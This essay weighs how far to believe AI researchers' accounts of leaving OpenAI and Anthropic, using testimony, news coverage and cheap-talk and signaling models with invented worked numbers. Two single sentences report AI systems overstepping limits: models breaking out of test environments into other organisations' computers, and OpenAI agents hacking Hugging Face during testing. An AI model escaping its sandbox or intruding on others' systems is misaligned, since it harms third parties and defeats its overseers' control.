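Ilya Sutskever, Leike's co-lead, was also a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist. In his farewell post of May 2024, he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial artificial general intelligence "under the leadership of" four people, including Altman and Brockman. He said he was leaving for a project that meant a great deal to him and that he would give details in due time. About a month later, he announced a new company, Safe Superintelligence.

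Anyone who followed the news knew that Sutskever had helped dismiss Altman the previous November and then supported his return. His testimony nearly 17 months after the farewell makes it hard to believe that the dismissal was a brief mistake he regretted, though a reader could reasonably have thought so before then.

Sutskever confirmed that he had sent a 52-page memo to OpenAI's three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. He began it by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and of undermining his executives and setting them against one another. When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked what action he had thought appropriate, Sutskever answered, "Termination." He had been considering Altman's removal for "at least a year", and had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman.

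Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he was worried about leaks. He kept it from Altman because he felt Altman would find a way to stop the discussions if he learned of them. Sutskever had also written a similar memo criticising Brockman. About six months later, he publicly expressed confidence in both men's leadership.

#### How much of the dispute was about safety

Most of the complaints in the testimony were about management, but one directly concerned safety. A section of the memo alleged that Altman had lied to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, about what the lawyer Jason Kwon thought of the deployment safety board, which reviewed models before release. The allegation concerned GPT-4 Turbo. A lie about whether a model needed a safety review would count as a safety dispute under almost any definition, because it concerns the company's honesty about its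 own checks.

But the evidence for the allegation is thin. Sutskever testified that he didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the board, or whether Altman had supported or opposed that. He had relied on Murati, who had also supplied most or all of the memo's screenshots, and he had not spoken to Kwon. He said he had thought he knew what happened, but that he "knew it through secondhand knowledge." When OpenAI's lawyer suggested that he had since learned facts that changed his view, he said no, he had learned how important firsthand knowledge is in such matters.

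If Sutskever got most of the material for his memo from Murati, her 2026 testimony against Altman corroborates the memo less than it seems to, because a reader who counts both of them as witnesses is partly counting Murati twice.

#### The big new vision

Near the end of the deposition, Molo asked Sutskever why he had left. Sutskever replied that, ultimately, he had "a big new vision" and that it "felt more suitable for a new company". Molo did not ask whether the quarrel with Altman had played a part. He then asked about the value of Sutskever's shares and, later, about the purpose of Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever described as doing "a new and different kind of research".

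Molo's client was suing OpenAI and would presumably have welcomed a grievance. Sutskever had also just confirmed far more damaging things about Altman, so he was hardly protecting him. His answer matches his farewell post, where he mentioned a project of his own, and what he did next. According to Calcalist's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure*, Safe Superintelligence raised more than $3 billion and reached a valuation of $32 billion, which makes it unlikely that the project was just a cover story.

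On the other hand, Sutskever's candour about the memo doesn't guarantee that he was candid about his motives. The lawyers had the memo in front of them, so he could not have denied writing it, but no document could have exposed a misleading answer about why he left. He also still owned a stake in OpenAI, which he said had risen in value since his exit, though his lawyer told him not to put a figure on it, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. But he told Molo he had not worried about losing his equity during the crisis of November 2023, so money may have influenced him less than it would most people.

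The dispute and the vision could both have led Sutskever to leave. He said that his idea was "more suitable" for a new company, but OpenAI's suitability depended partly on his position there. By Calcalist's account, Altman's return had left him effectively on the sidelines. A chief scientist who has spent a year hoping to replace the chief executive is in a much worse position to ask for staff and computing power to try a new kind of research than one the chief executive trusts. Sutskever could therefore have believed in his idea completely and still been unable to pursue it at OpenAI because of the dispute. Both would then have been decisive, like the offer and the lost argument in one version of Ines's story.

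It is also possible that he would have left even if the board had kept Altman out. Some of his testimony counts against this. He recalled being "very unhappy" about the proposed merger with Anthropic, and said he had definitely not thought that letting OpenAI collapse would serve its mission. Someone already planning to start another company might have cared less. A dated note or message showing when he first had the idea would help a lot. If he was already describing it to colleagues in the summer of 2023, the failed dismissal can't have inspired it, though the dismissal may still have determined where he would work on it.

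Sutskever's confidence that OpenAI would build safe AGI under Altman and Brockman is harder to accept. He may have changed his mind after seeing how strongly the staff supported Altman, or after realising how much of his evidence was secondhand. Or he may have wanted to be polite to a company he had helped to found and had nearly brought down. In the deposition, he also said that the person in charge of AGI would most likely be someone very good at handling power, that it would be "a lot like choosing between different politicians", and that it would be very hard for a saint to get there. Someone who believed that might honestly decide that Altman was good enough, but Sutskever gave this view in 2025, and "confident" was a strong word to use in 2024.

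Sutskever's testimony confirms the project he mentioned in his farewell post and adds a long and serious dispute that he left out. It doesn't strictly contradict his prediction about safe AGI, because someone can think his chief executive is dishonest and still expect the company to succeed. But readers should no longer treat the prediction as evidence that he was content with how OpenAI handled safety.

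### Coxon's first exit

Jacob Coxon left OpenAI and then Anthropic within the same year, and gave his reasons publicly only the second time. He had spent three years on pre-training and was not a safety researcher, but he resigned from Anthropic over safety. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he was quitting because AI companies were racing towards AI that improves itself, and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly."

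He criticized OpenAI itself, but his complaint about Anthropic was mostly about the industry. According to Nolan, he wrote that people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas people at Anthropic understood the danger but were racing to get there first. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he was worried about what the pressure to race would make it do later.

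The best evidence about his first exit is one clause in a news agency report. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) says that he considered Anthropic more cautious than OpenAI. The coverage of his resignation quotes nothing he said when he left OpenAI earlier that year. There may have been nothing to quote, since few reporters would have asked a little-known engineer why he was moving to the same kind of work at a rival.

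On that evidence, a safety comparison contributed to his move in 2026 and may have been decisive. It doesn't follow that he misled anyone, since the move came with no statement. A reader who had guessed that he moved for pay, or for colleagues he liked, would have been assuming a motive. Outsiders risk the same mistake when they classify other silent moves as motivated by safety or not.

His later account of OpenAI deserves some trust, because he told Axios that he still owned OpenAI shares and so stood to lose a little by criticising it. He had given up more at Anthropic, which he left two months before any of his shares would have vested. That sacrifice is evidence that he was sincere about why he left Anthropic, but not about why he left OpenAI. His four months at Anthropic may also have influenced how he later explained leaving OpenAI, since he formed his final view of the company in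 an atmosphere that he said sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia of OpenAI".

His tone has changed since he resigned. In September he considered Anthropic's efforts genuine, according to The Straits Times. In November, at a Stanford event that Grayson (2026) covered in *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown*, he said the leading labs paid only "lip service" to slowing down, to keep their employees from leaving in large numbers. He could hold both views, since in November he was talking about the companies "as financial entities", and sincere people can work for a company that responds mainly to money. But someone who read only the November remark would think he had resigned because Anthropic was insincere, which is not what he said at the time.

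By November he was also campaigning. He told Grayson that people needed to "start publicly freaking out more", and he worried at the event that he was "shouting into the wind". A campaigner has reason to put things strongly, so what he said in September is a better source for his motives at that time.

### What Zarkesh said three months later

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training models to operate computers, and came to lead an internal team that built research infrastructure. Zarkesh quit around late August 2026 and published the letter to former colleagues on 26 November. In it, Zarkesh attributed the decision "in part" to no longer feeling "confident that the world was better off because Anthropic existed".

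The press doesn't seem to have reported any statement by Zarkesh in August, so the letter gives a contributing reason for a departure that had none on record, rather than retracting an earlier account. "In part" implies other reasons, which could have been as ordinary as tiredness after two years at a fast-growing company. It also leaves open whether the doubts were decisive.

The letter is unusually helpful because Zarkesh describes how the doubts changed after leaving. Three months of talking to people at other labs, safety researchers and journalists gave Zarkesh "much more conviction" about some of the reservations that had led to the resignation. Zarkesh also writes about realizing only after leaving how much motivated reasoning went into defending Anthropic. If a reporter had asked Zarkesh in August, the answer might have been much milder and just as honest.

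The dates of the events in the letter help show which of them could have influenced Zarkesh's decision to quit in August. Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development under certain conditions in February, six months before Zarkesh quit, so that could have contributed. Zarkesh also credits the company for embedding outside evaluators, but it announced this in October, too late to have influenced the resignation. The letter is good evidence of what Zarkesh thought in November, but weaker evidence of why Zarkesh resigned.

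The document is also more generous than a summary would suggest. Zarkesh believes that Anthropic began from a sincere premise and that Amodei cares immensely about the world, and praises the company's research and its work on regulation. But Zarkesh objects that a company convinced of its own good intentions can justify almost anything that keeps it ahead. The objections to Anthropic's strategy do not include a claim that Zarkesh saw the company break a safety rule.

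### What shapes a later account

Delay removes some pressures on a researcher's account of why they left, such as the need for a reference or a wish to spare a team in the middle of a launch, but it adds others. People still tend to treat the later account as the true one and the first as merely polite.

| Exit | First statement | Later source | Delay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues, OpenAI | New project with more research (from OpenAI) | Amodei's interviews, Sutskever's testimony | Nearly 3 to 5 years | Adds |
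| Sutskever, OpenAI | Personal project, confidence in OpenAI | His own testimony | Nearly 17 months | Confirms the project, adds a dispute |
| Coxon, OpenAI | None reported | Coverage of his next resignation | At least 4 months | Adds |
| Zarkesh, Anthropic | None reported | Open letter | 3 months | Adds |

In October 2025, Sutskever could not confirm that he had resigned in May 2024, saying only that it sounded about right, and he had forgotten who asked him for the memo's screenshots. He was much surer of why he had left. That is normal, since people retell their reasons more often than the dates, but a reason that someone has repeated many times may have become simpler than it was. A message from the week of the exit is usually better evidence than a recollection from years later, even one given under oath.

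Later events can distort people's memories of why they left. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and got into other organisations' computers. Someone who left either company in 2025 over a vague unease may now connect it to these incidents and sincerely remember having worried about exactly that. A reader can test for this by asking whether the person mentioned that particular worry to anyone before the incidents.

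A new job can affect how researchers describe leaving the old one, because it gives them new interests and new colleagues. Amodei, as a rival of OpenAI, has an interest in how his departure is remembered, and a researcher who returns to an old employer, as Lilian Weng did, has an equally good reason to remember the first exit as friendly. People who join a campaign or a non-profit hear their new colleagues' explanations of events and absorb some of them. These influences don't make an account false, but an account is most persuasive when it runs against the speaker's present interests, as Hinton's did when he took back the heroic version of his departure from Google.

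Court testimony has an advantage over a podcast, because a witness can be punished for lying. But it can still distort someone's reasons for leaving, because lawyers choose their questions to win a case about something else. Musk's side wanted to know about Altman's honesty, while OpenAI's lawyer wanted to show that Sutskever had not checked his facts and that the board had been inexperienced. Only one question in a day of testimony was about why Sutskever left. Lawyers also prepare witnesses to answer only what they are asked. Sutskever's single sentence about a new vision may be short because the truth was simple, or because he was being careful to say no more than he had to.

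The repeated exit interviews raise the same difficulty, even though no lawyers were involved. When two accounts differ, a reader with no other information should assume that each leaves something out.

### Why the news exaggerates the failures

Amodei, Sutskever, Coxon and Zarkesh are a poor sample of people who leave AI companies. Later evidence revealed a disagreement in each case, but that doesn't show there is nearly always one to reveal, since the public learned about these four because they had disagreements. If a researcher moved to Lisbon to be near her parents and is still happy there, nobody would take her deposition or publish a story about why she left.

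Even among people who speak up, attention is extremely uneven. Fortune (2026) compared the audiences for three resignation posts. Coxon's passed 100 million views within days, Leike's 2024 post drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's letter about a world in peril drew about a million in its first 48 hours. A contented farewell gets far fewer views than any of these, so someone who judges from memory how AI researchers leave will mostly be remembering Coxon.

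An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose 100 researchers give benign reasons for leaving, and 20 of them omit a grievance that contributed to their exit. Over the next few years, interviews and lawsuits reveal the grievance in 10 of those 20 cases. Of the 80 researchers whose accounts were complete, only 4 say anything more that gets reported. Among the 14 researchers the public hears about again, 10, or 71%, gave incomplete accounts, compared with 20% of the original 100.

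In general, suppose a share *b* of benign accounts are incomplete, and an incomplete account is *r* times as likely as a complete one to return to the news. Incomplete accounts then make up *br* / (*br* + 1 − *b*) of those that return. In the example, *r* is 10 because half of the incomplete accounts returned and one in twenty of the complete ones did.

| True share incomplete | Seen in the news if *r* = 1 | If *r* = 3 | If *r* = 10 |
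|---|---|---|---|
| One in ten | 10% | 25% | 53% |
| One in five | 20% | 43% | 71% |
| One in three | 33% | 60% | 83% |

Nobody knows the value of *r* for AI researchers, but it is surely well above 1. If *r* is 10, more than half of the revisited accounts would look incomplete even at the lowest of these rates.

The same selection also hides failures. In the example, ten of the twenty grievances never came out, so the public knows about only half of the researchers who left something out. The news overstates the proportion of researchers who did this but understates their number. A reader who corrects only for the first error will become too trusting, and may take a few years without a revelation as proof that there was nothing to reveal. Those years are almost no evidence of that if the researcher was never famous and has not been called to court.

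Lawsuits bring out evidence on an even narrower range of subjects than journalism does. Musk's case produced sworn evidence about people near the top of OpenAI in November 2023, because his claims concerned how its leaders had behaved. If a researcher two levels down had argued fiercely about testing and then left with a cheerful post, the lawyers in that case would have had no reason to ask about it.

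A fair test would start with a list of people who left, made before anyone knows how their stories turned out. The ten names in Goldman's August 2024 article would be a small start, since they include people who criticised OpenAI, people who praised it and several whose reasons aren't public. An interviewer could ask all ten the same questions, promise not to publish their names with their answers, and count how many still give the reason they gave then.

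## Putting the evidence together

Until someone runs interviews like these, readers have to judge each denial from incomplete evidence. Economists have studied the very similar problem of how far to believe someone who knows more than you and cares what you conclude.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it carries no penalty in itself, whether it is true or false. The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). A sender who knows a fact sends a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. If the two want somewhat different decisions, the sender stays vague by dividing the possible facts into bands and revealing only which band the truth is in. In general, the receiver learns more when their interests are closer. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the sender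 can reveal everything if both sides want the same thing, and the receiver might as well ignore her if their interests are exactly opposed.

In an invented example, the seriousness of Ines's dispute over testing is a score from 0 to 10. Readers think every score is equally likely, and Ines wants them to believe a score one point below the true one. If she announced a number, she would take a point off, readers would learn to add it back, and she would have to take off more, until exact numbers became meaningless. But readers can believe her if she says only "minor" or "serious", with the line between them at 7. They guess 3.5 when she says "minor" and 8.5 when she says "serious". If the true score is exactly 7, she wants them to believe 6, which is equally far from both guesses, so she has no reason to move the line.

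"Minor" is then honest, but it covers 70% of the scale. If Ines wanted readers' estimates to be at least 2.5 points too low, perhaps because she owned a lot of shares, no dividing line would work and readers could learn nothing from her words.

Costly signals work differently. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how employers could recognise able workers when they can't observe ability directly. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with a certain amount of schooling and 1 to everyone else. The effort of completing that schooling is equivalent to losing 0.75 in pay for an able worker and 1.5 for a less able one. The extra pay of 1 makes school worthwhile only for the able worker, so schooling identifies ability even if it teaches nothing. Macmillan's textbook chapter *16.4 Signaling to Solve Asymmetric Information Problems* states the general condition that sending the signal must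 cost some types of sender less than others.

A researcher who says "I'm not leaving over safety" has almost nothing to lose by saying so if it's true. If it's false, she risks whatever she expects to lose if people find out, and she may also feel uncomfortable about lying, as experiments suggest many people do. Her denial is therefore weak evidence if nobody else could know her reasons, but stronger evidence if several colleagues saw the argument that preceded her departure.

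### What a false denial would cost

Colleagues are the people most likely to expose a false denial. If Ines lost her argument in a meeting of a dozen people, any of them could contradict her claim that there was no dispute. They would find it much harder to contradict "the dispute is not why I'm leaving", because they know what she said in the meeting but not what she would have done if she had won. Some may also stay quiet because they are under the same contractual restrictions or want to protect her.

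A court can compel people to say more about why they left. Rosie Campbell, whose 2024 message said she was leaving OpenAI after it closed her team, testified in May 2026 in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she again said she couldn't see a way to continue the work she wanted to do. She added that the directors who joined after Sam Altman's return had worried her because they lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. Her testimony added to her original account without undermining it.

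Mira Murati's recorded testimony was harsher than anything in her farewell. Khaleej Times quoted her concern about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". The testimony would have contradicted her if she had written in 2024 that she had no complaints about OpenAI's leaders, but she had written only that she wanted time for her own exploration. She also testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive in 2023, so even a serious complaint under oath doesn't show that someone left in protest.

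Testimony can also hurt someone other than the witness. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers cited Murati, Sutskever and the former director Helen Toner when they attacked Altman's credibility. Lawyers might also use other people's testimony against a researcher who had made a false denial. But few researchers will ever testify, and those below the top of a company know that they are unlikely to.

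Losing people's trust could harm a safety researcher more than it would harm most engineers. Other people often can't repeat her tests on an unreleased model, so they have to rely on her word. If they learn that she misled them about her resignation, they may doubt her results too.

A researcher who doesn't say whether she is leaving in protest faces none of these drawbacks. If she has a hidden dispute, she can thank her team and mention a new job without airing the dispute or lying about it. This is the main reason to think a voluntary denial is better evidence than silence, and we can estimate how much better.

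### A worked example with invented numbers

In an invented example, 1,000 safety researchers leave their companies, and a safety dispute contributes to 400 of the departures. Of those 400 researchers, 20% criticise the company, 70% don't mention a dispute and 10% deny there was one. Of the other 600, 80% don't mention a dispute and 20% deny there was one.

| Statement | Dispute contributed | Dispute did not contribute | Chance that a dispute contributed |
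|---|---|---|---|
| Criticises | 80 | 0 | 100% |
| Says nothing of it | 280 | 480 | 280 ÷ 760 = about 37% |
| Denies it | 40 | 120 | 40 ÷ 160 = 25% |

A reader who knows only that someone has left should put the chance that they left in protest at 40%. Revising that estimate with Bayes' rule lowers it to about 37% if the person is silent about their reasons and to 25% if they deny leaving in protest.

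The same calculation is quicker with odds. A 40% chance is odds of 2 to 3. The likelihood ratio of a denial is its probability if a dispute contributed divided by its probability if none did, here 10% ÷ 20%, or a half. Multiplying the odds by a half gives 1 to 3, which is a 25% chance. For silence the ratio is 70% ÷ 80%, or seven eighths, so silence changes the odds very little.

Now suppose contracts discourage criticism. Among the 400 researchers with a dispute, only 2% criticise the company, while 83% say nothing and 15% deny the dispute. The other 600 behave as before.

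| Statement | Dispute contributed | Dispute did not contribute | Chance that a dispute contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticises | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| Says nothing of it | 332 | 480 | 332 ÷ 812 = about 41% |
| Denies it | 60 | 120 | 60 ÷ 180 = about 33% |

A denial still lowers the chance that a researcher left over a dispute, but by less than half as much as before. Silence now raises it very slightly, because researchers with a dispute say nothing a little more often than those without one. If a company has secret exit agreements, readers can therefore learn almost nothing from the lack of criticism in a departing researcher's farewell.

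The least certain assumption is how many researchers with no dispute would say they have none. Someone moving to Lisbon to be near her parents may not think to mention safety. The next table again uses the case without contracts and changes only that number.

| Share of researchers without a dispute who deny one | Chance that a dispute contributed, after a denial |
|---|---|
| 5% | 40 ÷ 70 = about 57% |
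| 10% | 40 ÷ 100 = 40% |
| 20% | 40 ÷ 160 = 25% |
| 40% | 40 ÷ 280 = about 14% |

In the top row, a denial makes a dispute more likely because most people who deny having one do have one. How to read a denial therefore depends on how many people without a dispute would have written the same sentence in the same week. John Schulman left OpenAI less than three months after Jan Leike had accused it of neglecting safety, and anyone in his position would have expected readers to assume that he agreed with Leike. Even a contented researcher had good reason to deny leaving in protest, so Schulman's denial belongs towards the bottom of the table. An unprompted denial from someone leaving a company that nobody had accused of anything would belong nearer the top.

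A denial is most informative when the subject is in the news but nobody has asked the person directly, because people who have a dispute are also more likely to deny it when asked.

The starting figure of 40% is probably too high for most departures. If it were 20%, and contracts did not discourage criticism, silence would lower the chance to about 18% and a denial would lower it to about 11%. Those results fit the evidence from directors and exit interviews better.

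Readers can add further evidence by multiplying the odds again. After Ines's denial, the odds in the first example are 1 to 3. Suppose her company closed her team two months before she left, and that this happens twice as often to people who leave partly over a dispute as to other leavers. The odds become 2 to 3, which is 40% again, so the closure cancels out her denial. But each new fact must add new information. If a single reorganisation closed her team, changed her title and gave her a new manager, a reader who multiplies by two for each change will be far too suspicious.

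### What makes a denial more believable

Specific wording is the most useful thing to look for. Colleagues can contradict a statement like "I'm not leaving because of the computing budget", but there is almost nothing for them to contradict in "We part on excellent terms" or "a personal decision".

Freedom to speak matters nearly as much. A denial is more credible from someone with no secret contract and no large stake in the company.

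When a researcher gives a specific reason for leaving, such as returning to technical work, a next job that fits the reason supports it, and the opposite kind of job weakens it. A denial of protest is less believable if the researcher recently lost a team or authority, because that loss is another possible motive for leaving.

Consistency over time is most useful as evidence when the researcher's circumstances have changed. If she gives the same reason after selling her shares and leaving the industry, that adds evidence that repeating it to three reporters in one week would not. A reason that changes with each new employer should make readers more doubtful.

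A researcher who criticises the company on other matters is not simply polite to everyone. In October 2025, while still at OpenAI, Joshua Achiam objected to its subpoenas to non-profits. Goldman (2025) reported in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* that Achiam warned on X against conduct that would make the company "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". In the same thread he wrote that Musk was certainly out to get OpenAI, so he was still on its side in the lawsuit.

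Schulman's record is less helpful because he tends to leave on warm terms. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder John Schulman's brief stint at Anthropic comes to an end*, he praised Anthropic's "stimulating research environment" after only five months there. So his friendly tone towards OpenAI is weak evidence that he was content with it. His statement that OpenAI's leaders were committed to investing in alignment is better evidence, because it is a factual claim that could be wrong.

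Support from colleagues counts when they know something relevant. The friendly replies to Schulman's farewell, which Wccftech reported, showed goodwill but didn't confirm his reason for leaving. It would be far more useful if a teammate who had since left said that Schulman had been talking about hands-on research for a year. If a teammate remembered him complaining about a release, that would weaken his denial.

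### Applying the conditions to Schulman and Achiam

Schulman expressly denied one dispute, over support for alignment research. Achiam wrote only that there was no specific reason he left, so in the worked example he belongs with the people who say nothing about a dispute.

| Condition | Schulman | Achiam |
|---|---|---|
| Specific wording | Yes, on alignment research | No |
| Freedom to speak | Partly | Partly |
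| Fitting next job | Yes at first, but briefly | None named |
| No recent loss of role | Met, he had a promotion | Not met, he lost his team |
| Consistency over time | Little later evidence | Yes so far, over a few months |
| Criticism on other matters | No known example | Yes, while still employed |
| Support from colleagues | Warm words only | No public confirmation of his reasons |

Achiam had a financial reason to write a friendly farewell. When Musk's lawyers cross-examined him in May 2026, he confirmed that his stake in OpenAI was worth more than $10 million, according to The American Bazaar (2026). But his stake was presumably large in October 2025 too, and he still criticised the company then.

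Two details from 智东西's *OpenAI再失一名元老！敢跟马斯克拍桌子，Anthropic创始人给他送奖杯* (2026) slightly favour an ordinary exit. In late February Achiam had called the chief futurist's post "novel and experimental", so he may never have expected to keep it for long. He was also going to have a short handover with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser hired to lead OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, and people who quit in anger don't usually stay for a handover. But Ball's arrival may have left Achiam with less to do.

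The verdicts below answer the three earlier questions about Ines. The fractions are judgements based on all the public evidence, not results from the worked example.

| Question | Schulman | Achiam |
|---|---|---|
| Did he disagree with OpenAI on safety? | Unlikely on support for alignment research, unknown on its leaders and releases | Probably, at least to some degree |
| Did a safety dispute contribute to his exit? | Unlikely, about one in five | Less likely than not, about one in three |
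| Was a safety dispute decisive? | Very unlikely, less than one in ten | Unlikely, about one in ten |

Achiam's figures are higher mainly because he lost his team and never denied a dispute. His record of objecting openly keeps them from being higher still, as does the fact that losing a team can drive someone out for reasons unrelated to safety.

The figures for Schulman's exit would rise if a former colleague described a refused request for computing power or an argument over a release in the summer of 2024. They would fall if messages from that time showed him asking for a research job with no managerial duties. For Achiam, the most useful evidence would be a message about leaving, dated before OpenAI closed his team.

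### Mistakes in reading denials

Anyone who counts criticism of the company as evidence of a dispute must count the absence of criticism as at least slight evidence against one. In the first worked example, 400 of the 1,000 people have a dispute, or 40%. All 80 who criticise the company have one, which leaves 320 disputes among the other 920 people, or about 35%. Some readers still treat every denial as proof of concealment, reasoning that companies gag their staff, so a researcher who says there was no dispute must be hiding one. But criticism, silence and denial can't all be evidence of a dispute, and a reader who thinks they are has reached a conclusion before looking at the evidence.

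Readers also mistake a company's words for those of the person leaving. When Schulman left Anthropic, The Decoder at first had only the company's statement about new opportunities, and added his own words in an update. The two statements matched, but an article that said "Schulman left to pursue new opportunities" before the update would have presented the company's account as his.

Lists of departures encourage readers to infer one person's motive from other people's. 吕, for instance, described Achiam's exit as another typical case in an exodus of OpenAI's safety faction, alongside Sutskever, Leike and Murati. But Murati was the chief technology officer, and her known complaints were mostly about how Altman managed people. The impression also depends on whom the writer lists. Engadget's *OpenAI co-founder John Schulman has left Anthropic after less than a year* reports that Schulman left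 OpenAI at the same time as Peter Deng, a vice-president of consumer product. Schulman's exit looks like part of a safety exodus when listed with Leike's and like ordinary turnover when listed with Deng's, but neither comparison shows why he left.

The most serious mistake is to read "no protest" as "the company is safe". A contented researcher may have low standards, have seen only one part of the company, or be wrong. Schulman wrote that OpenAI's leaders were committed to investing in alignment research, which doesn't mean the research had worked. A few weeks after Achiam posted a friendly farewell, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face during testing. His post didn't help readers judge that risk, and he hadn't claimed it would.

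An angry resignation doesn't prove that a company is dangerous, either. Test results, incident reports, budgets and outside evaluations are better evidence of how a company handles risk. Departure statements can help readers decide which of these to ask for. After Leike's complaint, for example, it made sense to ask how much computing power OpenAI's safety teams had actually received.

### Whether it is fair to second-guess a leaver

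Anyone who questions a researcher's denial suggests that a named person has misled the public. The researcher may be unable to defend herself without revealing confidential information, and she can't prove what she would have done if a dispute had gone the other way. The suggestion can also hurt her standing with both employers, since the old one may think she has been talking to reporters and the new one may wonder what she will later say about them. If she left because of an illness, a divorce or a child in trouble, she would have to give up her privacy to correct the record.

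Judging a denial by statistics alone is especially unfair to the researcher who made it. If a quarter of denials were false, a reader could reasonably have 25% doubt about any one of them, but an article that treated a researcher as a liar on that basis would have a 75% chance of being wrong.

The public still has a serious interest in questioning these statements, because AI companies make decisions that could affect everyone and outsiders can't inspect most of those decisions. A head of safety who announces that she is leaving happily also reassures customers, regulators and investors, whether she means to or not. If nobody ever questioned such statements, a company could hide a dispute by paying people to speak politely about it.

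This argument is strongest for a statement's claims about the company. Schulman publicly praised OpenAI's investment in alignment, a matter of public concern, so journalists were entitled to check his claim against budgets and Leike's experience. They could do that without deciding whether Schulman's wish for hands-on work was sincere. The argument is much weaker for a junior researcher who thanked her team and said nothing about safety.

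Suspicion can also make future statements less informative. If reporters treat every denial as an admission, contented researchers may stop issuing denials. Most of the remaining denials could then come from people who do have a dispute, as in the worked example when only 5% of those without a dispute deny having one. Denials would then deserve more suspicion, partly because people had been too suspicious before.

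It seems fair to examine what a researcher's public statement claims, whether she was free to say more and what happened at the company around that time. A writer should publish a guess about why she really left only after asking her, and only with evidence about her in particular, such as a document or a witness. Her seniority also matters, because a vice-president who speaks for a safety programme has accepted more scrutiny than someone who ran its experiments. exechange does not score executives who leave because of ill health, and that rule is sensible here too.

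Most of what the public needs to know is about the company. Reporters can ask it whether its exit paperwork restricts criticism, how much computing power its safety teams requested and received, and who can stop a release. The company can answer these questions without anyone discussing why Ines took a job in the city where her partner lives.
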